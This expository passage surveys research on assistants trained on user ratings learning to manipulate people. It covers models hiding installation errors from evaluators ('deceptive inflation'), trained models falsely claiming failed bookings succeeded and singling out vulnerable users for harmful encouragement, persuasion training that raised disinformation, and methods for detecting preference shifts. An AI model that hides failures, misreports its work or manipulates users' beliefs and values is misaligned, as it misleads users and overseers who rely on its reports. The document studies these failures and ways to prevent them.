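Each design in the last section starts from a goal that a researcher wrote down, but in practice assistants learn much of what counts as a good answer from people's ratings. Suppose Ben and Carla each rate the conversation that led them to resign by how much they value that decision. Ben thinks he has a 50% chance, so he gives 30. If the assistant had told him the true odds, he would have kept his job and given 20. Carla gives 23, based on her new utilities. If the assistant had left her values alone, she too would have stayed and given 20. Because the corrupted conversations get higher ratings, an assistant trained on these ratings learns to corrupt other people's beliefs and preferences in the same way.

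Ben and Carla both rate honestly. Ben rates what he believes happened, so he can't mark the conversation down for misleading him unless he knows that it did. Carla rates by a standard that the conversation changed. At least the first of these problems appears in real ratings. In the audit of Claude, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief.

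### Rewarding the appearance of success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an AI learns from evaluators who see only part of what it does. If $s$ is what really happened and $O(s)$ is the part the evaluator sees, the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what happened and rates accordingly. Training then recovers not the true value $G(s)$ but

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big],$$

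which is how good things look to the evaluator.

In their main example, an assistant installs a driver for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also switch off error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the evaluator dislikes having errors hidden. A successful installation produces a message either way, but after a hidden failure the log looks as if the assistant had stopped after the driver.

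Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The evaluator values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding the failure looks like an improvement.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
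| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. With these values, it happens whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%.

More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the silent log at −4.4, so the assistant does better by trying the installation with errors showing, to prove that it isn't hiding anything, even though the true average is −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, and training favours a suboptimal policy over the optimal ones, that policy must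 show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Ben is like an evaluator who trusts a log because it shows no errors. He sees the praise but not the failed businesses that the assistant left out, and he takes the lack of warnings as a sign that there was nothing to warn him about. In theory he could protect himself. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI behaves will judge it correctly on average. But Ben would have to know how often his assistant praises bad plans, which is the sort of thing its developers struggle to measure.

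### What training on approval produced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit such ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open models on approval from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions and opinions on politics. The models behaved well at first, but after a few rounds of training they encouraged self-destructive wishes and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

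When only 2% of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their conversations. It behaved badly mainly with them and gave other users sensible advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, which makes sense if the harm appears only with a few users whom the tests don't imitate.

Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour in the emotional-support conversations, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. When the researchers let one of the trained models reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified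 harmful advice as good for the user. We can't be sure that such reasoning reflects what produced the answer, but it fits Byrnes's worry that an AI would describe its own influence in flattering terms.

The users in these experiments were simulated. The false bookings are a clear case of belief corruption, but a simulated user has no values to corrupt, so the encouragement shows only that training can produce behaviour that might change a real person's values. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users needn't be typical, because a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the behaviour. About five months after they published, a reward signal that OpenAI based on thumbs-up clicks contributed to the GPT-4o failure.

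Later work found similar trade-offs elsewhere. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training an assistant on the "Love Reactions" that real users leave on its answers. Across ten updates, the rate of Love Reactions predicted by a reward model correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper warns that this reward model, used alone, would put too much weight on a positive tone, and recommends combining it with checks on factual accuracy and safety. It also defends Love Reactions because they are associated with long-term retention. Retention is weak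 evidence that users' preferences are uncorrupted, since people who have come to depend on an assistant also keep coming back.

### Working out what the rater believed

If developers knew what Ben believed when he gave his rating, they could attribute the rating to that belief rather than to what really happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an older experiment in which people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake would learn that people wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

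Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of their installation problems in which ordinary training had failed. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, shown in the table above, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the ratings depend only on the average value of those two outcomes. Each is actually worth 10, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, the ratings would be the same if a success with error messages on were worth 0 and one with them off were worth 20. A system that inferred values of 0 and 20 would switch off error messages every time, and more ratings of the same sort wouldn't correct it. Lang and colleagues consider one of the three successes lucky, because the same ambiguity was present.

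The repair is reliable when other ratings provide the missing information. In another example, the assistant installs a package that reports only errors, so silence could mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it. The ratings of other logs are enough to work out the value of not trying. If developers also know how likely the evaluator thinks each explanation is, they can calculate the value of a silent success. Small errors in their estimate of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

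Lang and Forré give a more general version of this condition. They describe a rating as a sum over the features that a person cares about,

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega,$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person, having seen $o$, believes feature $\omega$ to be present, and $R_\omega$ is how much they like it. The ratings settle what the person values if their beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Suppose Ben cares about accuracy and encouragement, and assumes that encouraging advice is accurate. If he rates such advice at 8, all 8 points could be for accuracy, or all for encouragement. Someone would have to show him an encouraging answer that he knows is wrong, much as we corrected his forecast to find out what he wanted.

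In practice, nobody has a list of the features Ben thinks in or a record of his beliefs about them. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can sometimes replace the exact one. They suggest building the broader model from a large AI model, but they haven't tried this.

None of this would help with Carla, because these models let a person's beliefs vary but keep $R_\omega$, what they care about, fixed. If her ratings changed over the week, the system would try to explain the change as the result of a false belief, even though no false belief caused it.

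### Waiting for the outcome, or asking someone else

A simpler remedy is to let people see how things turned out before they rate the assistant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer, who rated the conversation either straight away or after seeing a language model's simulation of whether the purchase met their needs. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

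They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn a product's features only by asking the assistant.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
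| Value of the decision (−1 is an unsuitable purchase, 0 is none) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought, so immediate ratings did not show which assistant had misled them.

The experimenters gave shoppers their requirements, so the assistant couldn't change what they wanted. A delayed rating is much less useful when the assistant can change what people want. Suppose we simulate many outcomes for Ben and Carla, using the true chance of 30%, and average their ratings.

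| What the assistant does | Rating at once | Average rating after the outcome | Average by the person's old preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Ben his chance is 50% | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells Ben his chance is 30% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Talks Carla out of caring about security | 23 | 23 | 2 |
| Leaves Carla's values alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Delaying the ratings reverses the ranking for Ben but doesn't change it for Carla, because she judges the outcome by her new values. Looking for regret fails in her case for the same reason. A career is also harder to simulate than a purchase, and Liang and colleagues expect long chains of cause and effect to need more elaborate simulations.

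We could also ask someone who wasn't in the conversation, since the assistant has had no chance to flatter them beforehand. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't tailor its answer to that person's weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues find that training amplifies sycophancy because of the preferences raters express, rather than because of errors in the reward model. They take this as support for feedback from written rules or other AI models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can reward validation too.

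An outsider has to see more than Ben did. A fact-checker who reads only the transcript could confirm that three successful businesses exist and never learn about the failures. Full investigations are expensive, so Lang and colleagues mention combining a few of them with many cheap ratings. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI about what they can't see, though nobody yet knows how to make sure its answers are honest.

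A fact-checker would find nothing wrong in Carla's case. An outsider could still see that the assistant ignored her request to drop the subject. But outsiders would have to use their own values to judge whether she now cares too little about security. A cautious rater would mark down even a fair discussion that led to the same change, and a bold one might approve of the week of pressure.

### An assistant that wants what the user wants

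So far the assistant has been trying to earn a rating. In an *assistance game*, it shares the person's goal, and both succeed only if things really turn out well for the person. Only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from their behaviour. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies such games when neither side sees everything.

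One of their examples is close to the CUDA problem, but the assistant behaves better. The installation works half the time, and the log is off unless the assistant turns it on. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and her average rises to 0.5. The assistant shares that gain, so it turns the log on and reveals its failures.

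However, Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with exactly the right goal can have a reason to interfere with what the person observes. An assistant interferes in this sense when it gives the person less information than it could have given with the same effect on the world. For example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it has no way to tell her, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list.

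The assistant may also interfere with what she sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers of the same type, and the assistant will later choose between two types on her behalf. It can make one of the computers look like the other type and see which she picks. Both reasons for interfering disappear if she and the assistant can talk freely, but Emmons and colleagues point out that explaining things takes time and people sometimes misunderstand.

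The last reason is that people make mistakes. For example, someone has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. In a standard model of human error, people choose the better of two options with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in value as they see it. Readers of the summary choose correctly 98% of the time and get 3.93 on average. Readers of the manual almost always choose correctly when the difference is 7, but they choose the wrong setting 27% of the time when it is 1. Their average is 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

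Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can take that policy into account. She will be less certain than she could have been, but not misled. But most users don't know the policy. If an assistant left out some worrying details to keep Ben's decision simple, he would assume its answer was complete and might become overconfident. We would call that belief corruption even if the omission helped him choose well.

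The assistant would do worse with Carla. In an assistance game, the person's goal never changes, and everything she does is evidence about it. When Carla resigns, the assistant would conclude that she probably never cared much about security. It would treat her years of caution as mistakes or noise, and help her pursue her new values with growing confidence.

### Comparing a user with who they would have become

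To notice that it has changed a person's preferences, an assistant needs to estimate how they would otherwise have changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for recommender systems. The researchers train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and predicts how they would develop under a different recommender. The researchers then simulate a baseline that they trust, in this case a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes the person's "natural" preference shifts.

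In training, the new recommender scores each item the user picks in three ways:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_t, u_t) + r(x_t, u_0) + r(x_t, u_t^{\text{nat}})\,\big].$$

Here $r(x,u)$ is how much someone with preferences $u$ would value item $x$. The user has preferences $u_t$ by that point, started with $u_0$, and would have had $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ under the baseline. A recommender that makes someone love what they would otherwise have hated scores high on the first term and low on the others.

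They tested this on simulated users. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which made them easier to satisfy. An ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards those preferences. It scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the extra terms, the recommender scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Avoiding most of the manipulation reduced engagement by about 30%.

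Real developers can't observe their users' internal states, so the researchers also trained and evaluated recommenders using only the learned model. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the manipulative one, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

The 2022 method would not be enough for a chatbot, because it assumes a known link between what people prefer and what they pick from a list. A chatbot's users write whatever they like, and Ben and Carla ask for the same letter. The method also treats as a preference whatever best explains someone's choices at the time. If an assistant told Ben his true odds, he would stop asking for resignation letters. The method would count this as a large shift away from the baseline and penalise the assistant for correcting him. The assistant would have to estimate beliefs separately, for instance by asking users for forecasts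 and for the chance of success at which they would change their decision.

It would also need a baseline that people can have a conversation with. Random recommendations can serve as a baseline for a recommender system because people can still watch what it recommends, but they can't hold a conversation with an assistant that replies at random. A developer could instead use an assistant that answers only the question asked, and assign it at random to some volunteers for several months to see how their preferences develop. Comparing users with people who have no assistant will get harder as such people become rare.

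In the 2022 experiment, the researchers chose the baseline and gave the three terms equal weight. Their ideal baseline was a person who could take in all the available content and steer their own development, and they used random recommendations as a rough substitute. If a company chose its previous model as the baseline, any influence that model had on people would count as natural. A regulator would have less to gain but would be deciding how citizens' values ought to develop. It seems best to let Carla choose, provided she does so before using the assistant. She might ask it to compare her with someone who hears the same facts and arguments without the pressure.

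Even a well-chosen baseline would flag good changes along with bad ones. Carroll and colleagues accept this because no list of safe changes is complete, and they suggest treating a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate.

### Weighing the old Carla against the new one

Detecting a false belief therefore requires different records from detecting a changed preference. To check Ben's belief, it is enough to find out later how businesses like his did. To check whether Carla's preferences changed, someone must have recorded them beforehand, for instance by noting her switching point before that week. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit that record. Rewarding it for keeping her answers steady would give it a reason to discourage her from growing.

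The record still doesn't settle whose preferences count. Resigning is worth 2 by her old utilities and 23 by her new ones, and staying is worth 20 by both. If the old Carla gets a weight of $w$ and the new one gets the rest, resigning comes out ahead when

$$2w + 23(1-w) > 20,$$

which means that $w$ is less than 1/7. Anyone who gives her old self even a fifth of the say will tell her to stay.

That result depends on the units. Multiplying all of the new Carla's utilities by ten doesn't change her choices, so we can't tell from her behaviour which scale to use. But after the multiplication, resigning comes out ahead for any $w$ below 5/8, including an even split.

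In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct rule, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences are changing in ways that most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which self to serve. A friend who had known Carla for years would have noticed the change without a formula, and would probably have asked her about it.
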